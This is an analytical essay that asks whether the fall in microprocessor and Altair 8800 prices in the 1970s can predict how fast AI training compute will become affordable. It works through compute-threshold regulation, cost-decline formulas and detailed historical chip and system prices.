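# From the Intel 4004 to the Altair: Does the Microcomputer's Price Fall Predict How Fast AI Training Compute Will Spread?

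## The question and how a cost decline is measured

A microcomputer is a small computer built around a microprocessor, a chip that contains a complete central processing unit. Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor, the 4004, in 1971, when nearly all computers belonged to governments, universities and large companies. In January 1975 the magazine *Popular Electronics* featured the Altair 8800, a microcomputer kit from a small firm called MITS. More than 5,000 Altairs sold in the first year, and according to the Computer History Museum's *Altair 8800*, most buyers were hobbyists. By the end of the decade, shops were selling assembled microcomputers to families and small businesses.

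Only a few organisations can now afford to train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models, which takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Some writers expect this training to spread from institutions to individuals, as computing did. Prices from the 1970s survive, so one can calculate how fast they fell and ask whether the computing used in today's largest training runs will become affordable to small actors at a similar rate. The answer depends heavily on which price one follows, because the 4004 was cheap from the start and was never among the most powerful hardware of its day.

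The speed matters to regulators because several governments have written rules that apply to a model once its developer has used more than a set amount of computing to train it. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend such rules partly on grounds of cost. They estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final training run, at an hourly rate they admit is optimistic. Start-ups and university departments cannot afford that, so the rule does not affect them.

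That protection weakens as prices fall. More developers, including smaller ones, cross a fixed threshold, so the regulator has more of them to watch. Better training methods create the opposite problem, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay under the threshold. Heim and Koessler see reasons both to raise a threshold over time and to lower it. How soon a regulator has to choose depends on how fast prices fall.

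### Who draws the comparison

In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, Michael Ahn (2026), who teaches public policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, likens today's AI to the mainframe era, when users sat at terminals and depended on a central machine. Ahn expects AI to move onto personal devices, as computing did, and points to the improvement of small models and to the chips in new phones and laptops that can run models locally. But Ahn writes that personal AI "does not imply that individuals will train foundation models", meaning the large general-purpose models on which other products rest. Ahn expects central facilities to keep training those. Because Ahn predicts only that using and adapting AI will spread, the essay is not evidence about the spread of training.

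A more urgent version appeared in *Fortune*, where Bochev (2025) wrote in *AI isn't having a '90s internet moment* that "AI sits where computing did in the 1960s", powerful but open only to those with massive resources. Bochev proposes open standards and an exchange where companies could compare offers of computing and move between suppliers. Bochev has a commercial interest in this proposal as co-founder and chief executive of Compute Exchange, which runs an exchange for AI infrastructure, but the historical comparison could still be sound. Bochev gives no number for it, saying only that the earlier changes took decades and that technology now moves much faster.

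The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) drew the same parallel in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a keynote to start-up founders in San Francisco. He compared the use of large language models to time-sharing, because computing for them is still so expensive that it sits in central facilities and many users share it over a network, as they shared mainframes. He said the personal computing revolution for AI has yet to happen, but he didn't give a date for it either.

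People who work on AI governance have been more willing to name a number of years. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours interviewed Lennart Heim about compute governance, which means using control over AI chips to enforce rules on AI development. The introduction to *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), which is not in Heim's words, warns that more efficient algorithms may make it possible to train on a home computer what once took a supercomputer, with "only a decade or two left" before that happens. In the conversation, the host, Rob Wiblin, was gloomier and spoke of "a five- or 10-year era". Heim gave an estimate and showed how he reached it, so it can be checked.

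### Operations, training and the frontier

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, in a training run. One FLOP is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second, and the two are often confused because their names are similar. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace, a single A100 would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Developers finish in months because they run thousands of chips at once, and the cost comes from using that many chips.

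Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters, using data. Running a model means using the finished parameters to answer a question or carry out a task, and each use takes a tiny fraction of the operations that training took. Fine-tuning is a short further round of training that adapts an existing model. Heim and Koessler put its usual size in 2024 at around 1 percent of the main run. If a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, a hobbyist can run it and perhaps fine-tune it without paying for the original training. A fall in the cost of running models therefore does not show that training has become affordable.

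The frontier is the most powerful hardware, or the most capable set of models, at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier when Heim and Wiblin discussed it in 2023, but it had fallen behind long before late 2026.

### Entry price, fixed-performance price and frontier lag

"Computers became affordable" can mean at least three things, and comparisons with AI tend to slide from one to another.

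The entry price is the lowest price of any working product of a kind, however limited. The Altair cut the entry price of a computer to a few hundred dollars. But the basic kit could not do a bank's accounts, and its release did not necessarily change the price of the machines that did. The entry price of AI training is already close to zero, since a student can train a toy language model on a laptop in an afternoon. Regulators do not worry about toy models, so a further fall in the entry price has little bearing on their rules.

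The fixed-performance price is the price of doing the same work at successive dates. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an example from image recognition. Training a program to classify pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop of about two-hundredfold in four years.

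Two separate causes produce such a fall, and Pilz and colleagues write each as a function. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h represents hardware price-performance. Those operations yield a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a represents algorithmic efficiency, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions improve over time, as cheaper chips raise the number of operations per dollar and better methods raise the performance per operation.

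For training compute, the fixed-performance price can mean the price of a fixed *number of operations* or of a fixed *level of ability*. The first falls only as fast as hardware improves, while the second falls faster because methods improve too. Legislators write thresholds in operations, but most of the worry is about ability, and the rate of decline for one will be badly wrong for the other.

The frontier lag is the number of years between a level of performance first existing anywhere and a small actor being able to buy it. It can stay long even while the price of a fixed level of performance falls sharply, because the leaders keep improving. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which a given level of performance becomes cheaper and more people reach it, from a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance. The performance effect also helps rich developers,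 so by the time a hobbyist can afford what was once the best model, a better one exists.

### Years to affordability

Suppose that something costs C0 dollars today and that its price divides by the same number r every year. Call r the annual cost factor; if r is 2, the price halves yearly. After T years the price is C0 / r^T. Setting that equal to a buyer's budget, C1, and solving for T gives

T = ln(C0/C1) / ln(r)

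where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a machine that costs $1 million and a buyer with $1,000. The ratio is 1,000, whose logarithm is 6.91. If the price halves every year, ln(r) is 0.693 and the buyer waits almost exactly ten years. Sources state rates of decline in various ways, so it helps to see a few of them converted, for the same thousandfold gap:

| Rate of decline | Annual cost factor r | Years to fall a thousandfold |
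|---|---|---|
| Halves every 2.5 years | 1.32 | 24.9 |
| Halves every 2 years | 1.41 | 19.9 |
| Falls 30 percent a year | 1.43 | 19.4 |
| Halves every year | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| Falls tenfold every year | 10.00 | 3.0 |

If the price halves every year, raising the budget from $1,000 to $10,000 shortens a ten-year wait by only 3.3 years. An error in r changes the wait far more, as the table shows. The formula also gives the frontier lag if C0 is the price of a level of performance when it first appears. If each year's new frontier costs g times as much as the last, the lag grows by ln(g)/ln(r) years each year. When g is larger than 1, small actors fall further behind in time, even though every earlier level of performance keeps getting cheaper.

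Heim's estimate illustrates the formula. Wiblin asked when an individual could train GPT-4, which had cost about $100 million, for around $100,000. Heim assumed that better algorithms halve the required number of operations every year and that the price of an operation halves every two years. These assumptions contribute annual factors of 2 and 1.41, so r is 2.83. The formula gives a wait of 6.6 years to match GPT-4's ability; Heim, working aloud, estimated seven to eight. Matching GPT-4's training compute means paying for the same *number of operations*, so only the hardware factor applies and the wait is 20 years. Only this longer wait bears on when a small developer would cross a fixed compute threshold.

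Heim did not believe the short figure. The yearly halving came from research on image recognition and might not hold for language models. New ideas may become harder to find, and the leading companies had stopped publishing theirs. Memory on AI chips was also improving more slowly than their speed, so a small developer might have enough computing power but too little memory to hold the model. Wiblin replied that such obstacles add little delay when trends are exponential. If the job turns out to be four times harder, he said, that is "another year or two". At Heim's rate, the added delay is 1.3 years. This reply answers a one-off obstacle but not Heim's first two doubts, which concern the rate r itself, because a lower r lengthens the whole wait.

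### What a small actor can spend

The remaining term in the formula is the budget. The 1970s suggest two, one for a hobbyist and one for a small firm.

The Computer History Museum records the Altair's price as $439 in kit form. To convert an old price, the Minneapolis Fed, part of the US central banking system, multiplies it by the ratio of the new consumer price index to the old one. That index tracks what households pay for everything, so it is the right measure for a budget, where what matters is how much else a buyer gave up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) gives an index of 337.511 for October 2026. The US Inflation Calculator, a website that reprints the official series, gives 52.1 for January 1975 and averages of 53.8 for 1975 and 56.9 for 1976. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Consumer and Gross Domestic Price Indexes* (2003) gives the same two averages. In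 October 2026 dollars, $439 is about $2,840 using the index for January 1975, the month of the Altair's debut, and $2,750 using the 1975 average. MITS (1976) still listed the kit at $439 on 1 January 1976, equivalent to about $2,660 in October 2026 dollars.

For a firm, the relevant purchase was a complete system, with disks and a printer. MITS advertised configurations costing up to $10,000 in late 1976, and its own parts prices make that figure plausible. MITS's catalogue, *Altair Age Of Altair Catalog 1975* (1975), describes an engineering and accounting system with eight memory boards, a teletype, a line printer and two disk drives. At MITS's kit prices of January 1976, the computer, memory, teletype, printer and first drive add up to $6,729, without the second drive and several smaller boards. In October 2026 money, $10,000 is about $58,000 using the price index for December 1976, or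 $63,000 using the 1975 average.

Rounded down, these sums are $2,500 for a hobbyist and $50,000 for a small firm. If prices halve every year, the rounding adds no more than four months to any waiting time. Heim's individual has $100,000, twice the small firm's budget, and at Heim's rate of price decline could afford to train GPT-4 eight months before the firm.

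## Microprocessor prices from the Intel 4004 to the MOS 6502

Intel was founded in 1968 to make memory chips, and it took on custom work to earn money while it found buyers for them. In April 1969 it agreed to develop parts for the Japanese calculator maker Busicom. Aspray (1997), in *The Intel 4004 Microprocessor*, traces the money behind the contract to Sharp, a competitor of Busicom. Tadashi Sasaki, a senior manager at Sharp, told Aspray that he had secretly given Busicom 40 million yen on condition that it hire Intel.

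Busicom's engineers brought a design that, in Aspray's account, needed twelve chips, each in a package with 36 or 40 pins to connect it to the circuit board. Ted Hoff, the Intel engineer who dealt with them, thought this would cost too much. In the Computer History Museum interview *Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor on their contributions to the Intel 4004* (2006), Hoff recalled a target of about $6 a chip, when a 40-pin package alone would cost around $5. He proposed a small general-purpose processor instead. A program in a memory chip would make it behave like a calculator, so software could replace most of the special circuits. Busicom's managers accepted the plan in October 1969. The design used four kinds of chip, all in 16-pin packages: the 4004 processor, a program memory, a data memory and a chip for extra connections.

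*Chip Hall of Fame* (Cass, 2018) recounts that the project was understaffed. Intel had nobody free to design the chips until Federico Faggin joined in April 1970, and Faggin had a fully working 4004 by March 1971. By then Busicom was facing competition from cheaper calculators and asked Intel for lower prices. Intel agreed in May 1971 in return for the right to sell the chips for uses other than calculators. According to Intel's history, the company also returned Busicom's $60,000 investment. Hoff remembered engineering charges of about that size but believed that Busicom had never paid them. Intel advertised the 4004 to the public in November 1971.

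The 4004 contained about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a digital circuit. It worked on four bits (binary digits) at a time, enough to hold one decimal digit. Intel's data sheet gives 10.8 microseconds for a basic instruction, or about 92,600 instructions a second, and 850 microseconds for adding two eight-digit numbers. Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, who designed the chip, later rounded the speed up to 100,000 instructions a second, while Aspray gives 60,000. Aspray's figure could also be right, because some instructions took twice as long as the basic kind, and a program with equal numbers of each would run at roughly 60,000 a second.

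Much of the slowness came from the small package. With only four pins for data, the 4004 needed three steps to send a memory address, two to receive an instruction, and then three more to carry it out. Faggin said at an anniversary event, transcribed in Microprocessor Report (2006), that a 40-pin package would have made the chip about three times as fast. Hoff estimated that buyers who wanted speed could instead build a processor 10 to 100 times faster than the 4004 from about $100 of ordinary logic chips.

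### What Intel charged for the 4004

The Chip Letter's newsletter article *Little Power In A Small, Cheap Package* puts the price in the Busicom contract at $19.50 for each 4004 and around $70 for a complete set of chips with memory, but cites no document for either figure. Hoff remembered the 4004's price as "$20 or $30", which is compatible with the $19.50 figure. Busicom presumably paid less after the 1971 concession.

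The evidence for the open-market price is better. At the anniversary event, Hoff had copies of an Intel price list from September 1972, ten months after the launch. The 4004 cost $60 for a single chip and $30 each for 100. According to Hackaday's *Inventing the Microprocessor* (2018), the $60 price applied to orders of up to 24. *MOS/LSI launches the low-cost processor* (Lapidus, 1972), a trade article from the same autumn, is consistent with the list. It gives a price of under $50 for a 4004 and one program memory chip together, for buyers of 100.

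The 4004 was therefore never expensive. At $60, it cost about a seventh of what MITS would charge for the Altair kit in 1975, so a hobbyist could have bought one in 1972. A usable computer built around it cost far more. Intel sold a circuit board with a 4004 and sockets for memory, and Hoff put the price of a full board at about $2,400, forty times that of the processor. Most of that paid for the sixteen erasable memory chips that held programs. Ed Gelbach, who ran Intel's marketing, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History Panel on the Development and Promotion of the Intel 8008* (2006) that these chips cost around $100 each.

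### From the 8008 to the 6502

Intel's next processor, the 8008, also began as a custom job. Stan Mazor, who worked with Hoff on both chips, remembered an agreement to supply a terminal maker with 100,000 of them at $30 apiece. The customer lost interest, and Intel put the chip on general sale in April 1972. It started at $120, or $180 for a faster version, according to Hal Feeney, who designed the chip. Lapidus reported that equipment makers buying in quantity paid $60 by that November. The 8008 handled eight bits at a time, but its price didn't include the roughly 20 supporting chips needed to connect it to memory and other devices.

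The 8080 followed in April 1974 at $360 for a single chip. Histories of the period also report a volume price of about $75, but that figure is less certain than the 4004's because it comes from later accounts rather than a price list. Motorola released a competing eight-bit processor, the 6800, the same year. By 1975 both chips were selling for nearly $200, according to IEEE Spectrum's *6502 Micro-processor*.

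In September 1975 a small company, MOS Technology, undercut them both with the 6502, at $25. Its designers included eight former Motorola employees who had worked on the 6800. Chuck Peddle, who led them, told IEEE Spectrum that his wife sold the chips from two glass jars at a trade show. He admitted in 2016 that most of the chips below the top layers didn't work. So people did buy chips at $25, but the company set that price before it could make them in volume. Motorola responded by cutting its price before the end of the year, reportedly to $69 for a single 6800.

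### Why processors became cheaper

Manufacturers make many copies of a chip at once on a thin disc of silicon, a wafer, then cut them apart and package those that work. If a wafer costs W to process and holds N chips, and a fraction Y of them work (the yield), each good chip costs

W / (N × Y)

before packaging and testing. A smaller chip helps twice, because more copies fit on the wafer and each copy is less likely to contain a flaw.

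Intel's early advantage was a way to make smaller transistors. Every transistor of this type has a gate, an electrode that switches the current on and off. Most companies made the gate of metal and had to leave room around it in case it was misaligned. In the silicon-gate process, which Faggin had helped develop at his previous employer, the gate is made of silicon and serves as the stencil for the regions on either side, so it lines up with them automatically. Faggin said that this made the 4004 about twice as dense as metal-gate chips and four to five times as fast.

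Texas Instruments' attempt to build the same processor as the 8008 gives an idea of how much the method helped. Its metal-gate version measured about 220 thousandths of an inch on each side, against 124 by 171 for Intel's, making it 2.3 times as large in area. Mazor pointed out that automated layout had left part of the Texas Instruments chip unused, so the gate accounts for only some of the difference. By area alone, a two-inch wafer of the time had room for about 150 of the Intel chips or 65 of the larger ones. If flaws fall at random, the chance that a chip has none shrinks exponentially with its area. Under the illustrative assumption that half of the Intel chips worked, only about a fifth of the larger ones would, and the same wafer would produce about 74 good Intel chips or 13 good Texas Instruments chips.

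Silicon gates explain why Intel could sell the 4004 cheaply in 1972, but less of what happened after 1974, because Motorola and others had adopted them by then. The 6502's designers saved money mainly by leaving things out. *2-1/2-generation µP's*, Cushman's article in the trade magazine EDN of 20 September 1975, describes the changes from the 6800. The designers removed one of its two accumulators, the registers that hold the results of arithmetic, kept 55 of its 72 instructions, and dropped the bulky circuits that let other devices take control of the address lines. The first 6502s measured 168 by 183 thousandths of an inch, and MOS Technology planned to shrink them to 153 by 168, a cut of about 16 percent in area.

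Even so, the 6502 that sold for $25 was larger than the 8008 that had sold for $120, so chip size cannot explain the price difference. Better production could explain some of it. MOS Technology was about to move to three-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of two-inch ones. Bill Mensch, another of the 6502's designers, told IEEE Spectrum that its simple instruction set and its manufacturing process together "yielded 10 times as many good chips as the competition". That advantage would be more than enough to explain the low price, but Mensch was describing his own product, and the jars of dud chips suggest that MOS Technology did not yet have such an advantage on the day of the launch.

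Intel's processors gained pins even though microprocessor prices fell over the period. Small packages kept the 4004 cheap, and the 8008 had only 18 pins, but Faggin fought Intel's managers for a 40-pin package for the 8080 and won. Intel had accepted a more expensive package to get a faster chip, so saving on pins helps to explain the low starting price in 1972 but not the fall in prices after the 8080. By 1975, manufacturers could make a comparable saving by using fewer chips around the processor. Cushman described new designs with built-in clocks and combined memory chips, which would let a manufacturer build a complete small system from two or three parts.

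The largest cause of the fall after 1974 was probably that the early list prices had little to do with the cost of making the chips. On the museum's panel, Gelbach said that Intel had chosen $360 for the 8080 because it expected the chip to replace IBM's System/360, a family of mainframes. Feeney said instead that the 8080 had to cost more because it was better than the 8008. Neither mentioned what it cost to make. Dave House, a former Intel manager who moderated the panel, said of the 8008 that "the cost was never a limit", since Intel made too few for the yield to matter much. Intel had also been willing to sell the 8008 for $30 in bulk before it listed single chips at $120.

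A company can charge prices like these only while customers have few alternatives, as they did in 1972. Lapidus listed a three-chip processor from American Micro-systems at $300 for equipment makers, but according to Mazor the company never managed to make it. Faggin said that rivals' metal-gate processors were too expensive to compete until about 1973 or 1974. Hank Smith, Intel's first microprocessor marketing manager, explained on the panel that customers who had written software for an Intel chip were also reluctant to switch. Then the 6502 appeared at an eighth of the price of its competitors. Tom Bennett, who had designed the 6800's architecture, told Cushman that Motorola would probably lose a lot of business to the 6502 if it "just sat still", and that the company was already shrinking its own chip.

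### What annual rate the prices give

Comparing different pairs of these prices can give almost any rate of decline. The table below shows the annual cost factor r for several pairs and, in the last column, how long a thousandfold fall would take at each rate.

| Comparison | Prices | Years between | Annual cost factor r | Years to fall a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4004 for 100 or more, September 1972, to one 6502 | $30 to $25 | 3.0 | 1.06 | 114 |
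| One 4004, counted from its launch in November 1971, to one 6502 | $60 to $25 | 3.8 | 1.26 | 30 |
| One 4004, counted from the price list of September 1972, to one 6502 | $60 to $25 | 3.0 | 1.34 | 24 |
| One 8080 in April 1974 to one 8080 in September 1975 | $360 to nearly $200 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 8080 in volume (reported price) to one 6502 | $75 to $25 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 9 |
| One 8080 at list price to one 6502 | $360 to $25 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 4 |

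The price of a microprocessor rose if the starting point is instead the $19.50 that Busicom reportedly agreed to pay. None of the factors is adjusted for inflation, which was high in these years, so real prices fell somewhat faster.

The factor of 1.26, which follows the entry price, assumes that the 4004 already cost $60 at its launch, although the price list dates from ten months later. Measuring from the date of the list raises the factor to 1.34. Both factors treat the 4004 and the 6502 as the same product, but the 6502 was much faster. At its normal clock speed it finished its shortest instructions in two microseconds, against 10.8 for the 4004, and it handled twice as many bits at a time. On that crude measure it worked about eleven times as fast for less than half the price, a gain of about 26-fold per dollar, or a factor of about 3 a year over three years. This rate of improvement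 in hardware price-performance is much more relevant to training compute than the change in the price of a chip. But it describes two cheap controllers, and machines at the frontier of the 1970s may have improved at quite a different rate.

Differences in performance distort the two comparisons between the 8080 and the 6502 less. Cushman cited benchmarks in which the 6502 beat both the 8080 and the 6800 on four of five tests, though he added "if accurate". A buyer who switched to the 6502 therefore gave up little speed, although software written for the 8080 would not run on it. The factor of 2.2 is flawed because it compares a bulk price for the 8080 with a single-unit price for the 6502. A bulk buyer of the 6502 may well have paid less than $25, in which case the true factor would be higher. The starting figure of $75 is also the least certain price in the table.

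The factor of 6.6 a year compares single-unit prices at both ends, but it covers only 17 months and starts from a price that Intel had set far above cost. Much of the fall came from the loss of that margin, which could happen only once. Had prices kept falling at the same rate, a $25 processor would have cost about nine cents three years later. The 8080's price is a useful check because the product did not change. It roughly halved over the same 17 months, a factor of about 1.5 a year, and part of that decline was probably lost margin too.

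### EDN's forecast of a $10 processor

Cushman expected the fall to continue. He estimated that the new low-cost processors and their supporting chips would drop to $10 "sometime in 1976". The parts for a minimal system would then cost $20 to $30, and a complete working board, with its power supply, under $50. He expected this because manufacturers had told him that they could usually redesign a processor to make it at least 25 percent smaller, and that it would eventually run 50 to 100 percent faster than its first specification. A fall from $25 to $10 by the end of 1976 would mean that the price fell by a factor of about 2 per year, or more if it reached $10 earlier in the year.

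Later prices offer only a loose check on Cushman's price. In 1996 Faggin and colleagues put the price of a typical microcontroller, a processor with its memory and connections on the same chip, at between 30 cents and $10. The industry had therefore reached Cushman's price by then, but it may not have done so in 1976. Cushman also did not state how many chips a customer would have to buy to get the price, and the 4004's price had varied twofold with the quantity ordered.

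The same figures from 1996 show that the price of the cheapest processors fell slowly over a longer period, from $25 in 1975 to 30 cents in 1996. That is an annual cost factor of 1.23, close to the 1.26 between the 4004 and the 6502. The cost of the silicon itself fell much faster. Faggin and colleagues calculated that by 1996 the circuits of the whole Busicom calculator set, including memory, would cost about half a cent to manufacture, excluding the pads that connect a chip to its pins.

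## What an Altair 8800 cost to buy and to use

Ed Roberts, who ran MITS, co-wrote the article that introduced the Altair in the January 1975 issue of *Popular Electronics* (Roberts and Yates, 1975). Readers could buy the circuit boards and components for $298, a complete kit for $397, or an assembled and tested machine for $498. The complete kit contained an Intel 8080 processor, a power supply, 256 bytes of memory, and a metal case with 25 switches and 36 lights. A byte is eight bits, enough to store one letter, so the memory could hold three or four lines of typed text.

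The kit had no keyboard or screen. To enter a program, the owner set eight switches to represent one byte in binary, pressed another switch to store it, and repeated this for each byte. The lights showed the results in binary too. The memory lost its contents when the power went off, so the owner had to enter everything again. In a 1974 brochure, MITS recommended a machine of this size for simple programming and "some control applications". According to Wikipedia's *Altair 8800*, early owners could do little except write programs that made the lights blink.

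By 1 April, MITS's price list had raised the kit from $397 to $439 and no longer included any memory. The Computer History Museum also records the $439 kit as "without memory". A board with the original 256 bytes cost another $103. MITS's order forms from that spring listed the kit and board together at $542, with a special offer of $497 for readers of the magazine. At list prices, a buyer in April therefore paid 37 percent more than a buyer in January for the same machine.

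### A system that could run BASIC

BASIC is a programming language that uses English words such as PRINT and IF, so it is far easier to use than binary switches. Bill Gates and Paul Allen wrote a version for the Altair, but it needed much more memory than the kit had. The smallest version required 4K of memory (4,096 bytes) and left only about 750 bytes for the user's program. The next version required 8K and left about 2,000 bytes.

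MITS sold a bundle, Altair BASIC I, that included everything a BASIC programmer needed. Its kit price in April 1975 breaks down as follows:

| Part | Kit price |
|---|---|
| Altair 8800, without memory | $439 |
| Two 4K memory boards | $528 |
| Terminal with keyboard, 32-character display and cassette interface | $780 |
| Serial interface, to connect the terminal | $119 |
| Cooling fan and connectors | $27 |
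| 8K BASIC | $75 |
| **Total** | **$1,968** |

MITS presented this price as $2,393 less a discount of $425. The whole discount was on BASIC, which MITS listed at $500 on its own but sold for $75 to anyone who also bought an Altair with 8K of memory and an interface.

A kit that could run BASIC therefore cost $1,968, about five times as much as the kit in the magazine. The terminal and memory made up two-thirds of that total, and the computer itself 22 percent. MITS reportedly paid Intel $75 for each 8080, less than 4 percent of the total, so even a free processor would have made little difference to the system's price. In October 2026 dollars, the system cost about $12,300, five times the $2,500 hobbyist budget, which is based on the bare kit.

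A hobbyist could spend less. *MITS Advert* (2023), a web page on the company's advertising, lists a BASIC system with an interface but apparently no terminal for $995 in August 1975. In its Christmas catalogue that year, MITS introduced a smaller computer, the Altair 680, with 1K of memory and a built-in interface. The kit cost $293, then $345 in the new year, and MITS suggested connecting it to a surplus teletype, a kind of electric typewriter, for under $100. But MITS did not yet have a BASIC for the 680. Owners of the 8800 could also get BASIC without paying. According to *MITS Advert*, a BASIC tape disappeared for a while when MITS visited the Homebrew Computer Club, a group of Californian hobbyists, and 50 copies turned up at the next week's meeting.

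The total does not include assembly, delays, faults or repairs. Buyers had to solder the kit together or pay MITS $182 more for an assembled computer. MITS quoted 60 days for delivery but, according to Wikipedia, took months to meet that promise. The 4K memory boards had design faults, and MITS refunded customers $50. After the 90-day warranty, MITS charged $22 an hour plus parts for repairs.

### Disk and accounting systems

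MITS sold three larger bundles as well. The table compares their prices in April 1975 with those of January 1976.

| System | Main contents | April 1975, kit | April 1975, assembled | January 1976, kit | January 1976, assembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC | 8K memory, terminal | $1,968 | $2,461 | $1,712 | $2,265 (corrected) |
| Extended BASIC | 12K memory, terminal | $2,225 | $2,806 | $1,893 | $2,566 |
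| Disk | 16K memory, terminal, two disk drives | $5,074 | $6,649 | $4,714 | $6,397 |
| Engineering and accounting | 32K memory, teletype, line printer, two disk drives | $8,502 | $10,489 | $7,938 | $9,985 |

The April prices come from a scan of the original list, but the January prices come from a transcription with at least one error. The transcription lists the assembled BASIC system at $7,265, which is more than the assembled disk system. The parts add up to about $2,255, so the correct price is almost certainly $2,265. The other January prices look right. The scanned Christmas catalogue has the same prices for the terminal, printer and disk drives. It lists the 4K memory board kit at $264, against $195 in January, but Wilson also gives $195 in *Altair Price List as of July 1, 1976*, so MITS had probably cut the price around the new year.

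Over these nine months, the price of the BASIC kit fell by an annual cost factor of 1.2 and the price of the accounting kit by only 1.1. Memory prices fell much faster, by a factor of 1.5 a year for the 4K board and 2.2 for the 1K board. But MITS did not change its prices for the terminal, teletype, printer or disk drives, and the last three made up about 70 percent of the accounting system's cost. These factors describe one company over less than a year, which is too little evidence for a general rate. They show why the price of a system could fall much more slowly than the price of its chips.

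The basic computer became more expensive. By July 1976, according to Wilson's list, MITS was charging $539 for the kit of its successor, the 8800A, and $840 for the improved 8800B. The terminal kit had gone up from $780 to $890.

### Why Intel's own computer cost more

Intel had sold its own computer, the Intellec 8, since about 1973. Wikipedia describes it as functionally similar to the Altair and typically sold for "a very profitable $10,000". When customers asked Intel why they should pay that when an Altair cost $400, some of its salesmen replied that MITS was using inferior chips. Both companies denied this in writing in 1975, but Columbia University lecture slides from 2018 still quote a version of the claim. Even if it were true, it would explain little of the price difference, because paying Intel's full list price of $360 for the 8080 would have added only $285 to the cost of each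 Altair.

Most of the gap comes from comparing a bare kit with a complete system. Kip Crosby (1994), in *The Analytical Engine*, puts the price of an Intellec 8 at $2,395, and the Centre for Computing History's *Intellec 8* gives $2,398 for 1973. The basic machine came assembled. Intel's 1976 catalogue lists seven modules, including a device for writing programs permanently into memory chips.

Peripherals can account for the rest of the $10,000. According to Wikipedia's notes, a later Intellec with 16K of memory cost $3,950 in October 1976, a display console cost $2,240 and a printer cost $3,200, for a total of $9,390. At MITS's January 1976 prices, an assembled Altair with 16K of memory, a terminal, a printer, an interface and a fan cost about $4,800. Intel was therefore charging roughly twice as much as MITS for similar equipment, although the ratio between the headline prices is 25.

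Without Intel's costs, we can only guess how much of that remaining factor of two was profit. Some of it paid for better equipment, since Intel sold a high-speed printer, while MITS's terminal displayed only 32 characters at a time. Intel also offered tools that MITS did not, such as an emulator that stood in for the processor while engineers tested a new product. Crosby lists assemblers, debuggers and a compiler for a more advanced programming language, all of which Intel had to write and support.

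The two companies also targeted different customers. Intel's brochure for the Intellec was aimed at manufacturers that wanted to build Intel's chips into their own products, and according to the Centre for Computing History, Intel did not sell these machines to the general public. A manufacturer could justify a few thousand dollars if the machine shortened an engineering project. MITS sold to people spending their own money. It only broke even on the basic Altair and relied on memory boards and other options for its profit, so the kit was cheap partly because MITS expected its buyers to buy more later.

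### Hobbyists and the ready-built machines of 1977

Demand surprised nearly everyone at MITS. Forrest Mims, who had founded the company with Roberts, recalled in Make:'s *The Kit That Launched the Tech Revolution* that he had predicted sales of a few hundred at most. Roberts had told his bank that MITS would sell 800. MITS received 1,000 orders in February 1975, and it had shipped about 2,500 machines by the end of May and 5,000 by August. The Computer History Museum's *Altair 8800 microcomputer* reports Roberts's claim that the Altair increased the number of installed computers by 1 percent every month in 1975 and 1976.

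Far fewer people paid for a system that could run BASIC. *MITS Advert* puts sales of BASIC in the low hundreds while MITS was selling about 1,000 Altairs a month. Copying explains some of the difference, so we can't tell from the sales figure how many owners had a system that could run BASIC. But the figure is a reason not to count every Altair sold as a working BASIC computer.

In 1977, three companies began selling assembled computers with a keyboard and with BASIC stored in a permanent memory chip. The Apple II cost $1,298 with 4K of memory, and the buyer had to supply a screen. Commodore's PET cost $795 with 8K and a built-in screen and cassette recorder. Tandy sold the TRS-80 through its Radio Shack shops for $600 with 4K, a screen and a recorder. Apple and Commodore both used MOS Technology's 6502 processor.

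These machines can be used to estimate how fast the price of fixed performance fell. An assembled Altair with 4K of memory, a terminal and BASIC cost about $2,050 in the spring of 1975. In August 1977, the TRS-80 could do the same work for $600, so the price fell by a factor of about 1.7 per year. With 8K of memory, the price fell from $2,461 for the Altair to $795 for the PET, a factor of about 1.6 per year. The true rate was somewhat higher, because the newer machines kept BASIC in a separate chip, which left most of their memory free for the user. They also showed a full screen of text, while the MITS terminal showed a single row of 32 characters.

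Over the same period, the price of a computer that could run BASIC fell by about 70 percent, but the price of the cheapest computer advertised in magazines rose by half, from $397 for the Altair kit to $600 for the TRS-80. Advertised prices alone would therefore give the false impression that computers had become more expensive.

Sales grew quickly once buyers no longer had to solder their computers together. Tandy sold about 10,000 TRS-80s in roughly the first six weeks, twice as many machines as MITS had shipped by August 1975. It sold about 55,000 in the first year. Apple sold about 7,600 Apple IIs in its 1978 financial year, then 35,000 in 1979 and 78,000 in 1980.

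### When small firms bought

A small firm could have afforded a computer in 1975, but MITS had not finished its accounting software. The company's accounting system cost $10,489 assembled, or about $66,000 in October 2026 dollars. The kit cost about $53,000 in 2026 dollars, close to the small firm's budget of $50,000. The catalogue that advertised the system described "a complete accounting software package" as still under development, and the operating system for the disk drives was also unfinished. A firm that ordered the system that year would have had to write its own accounts program or adapt one of the BASIC programs already in circulation.

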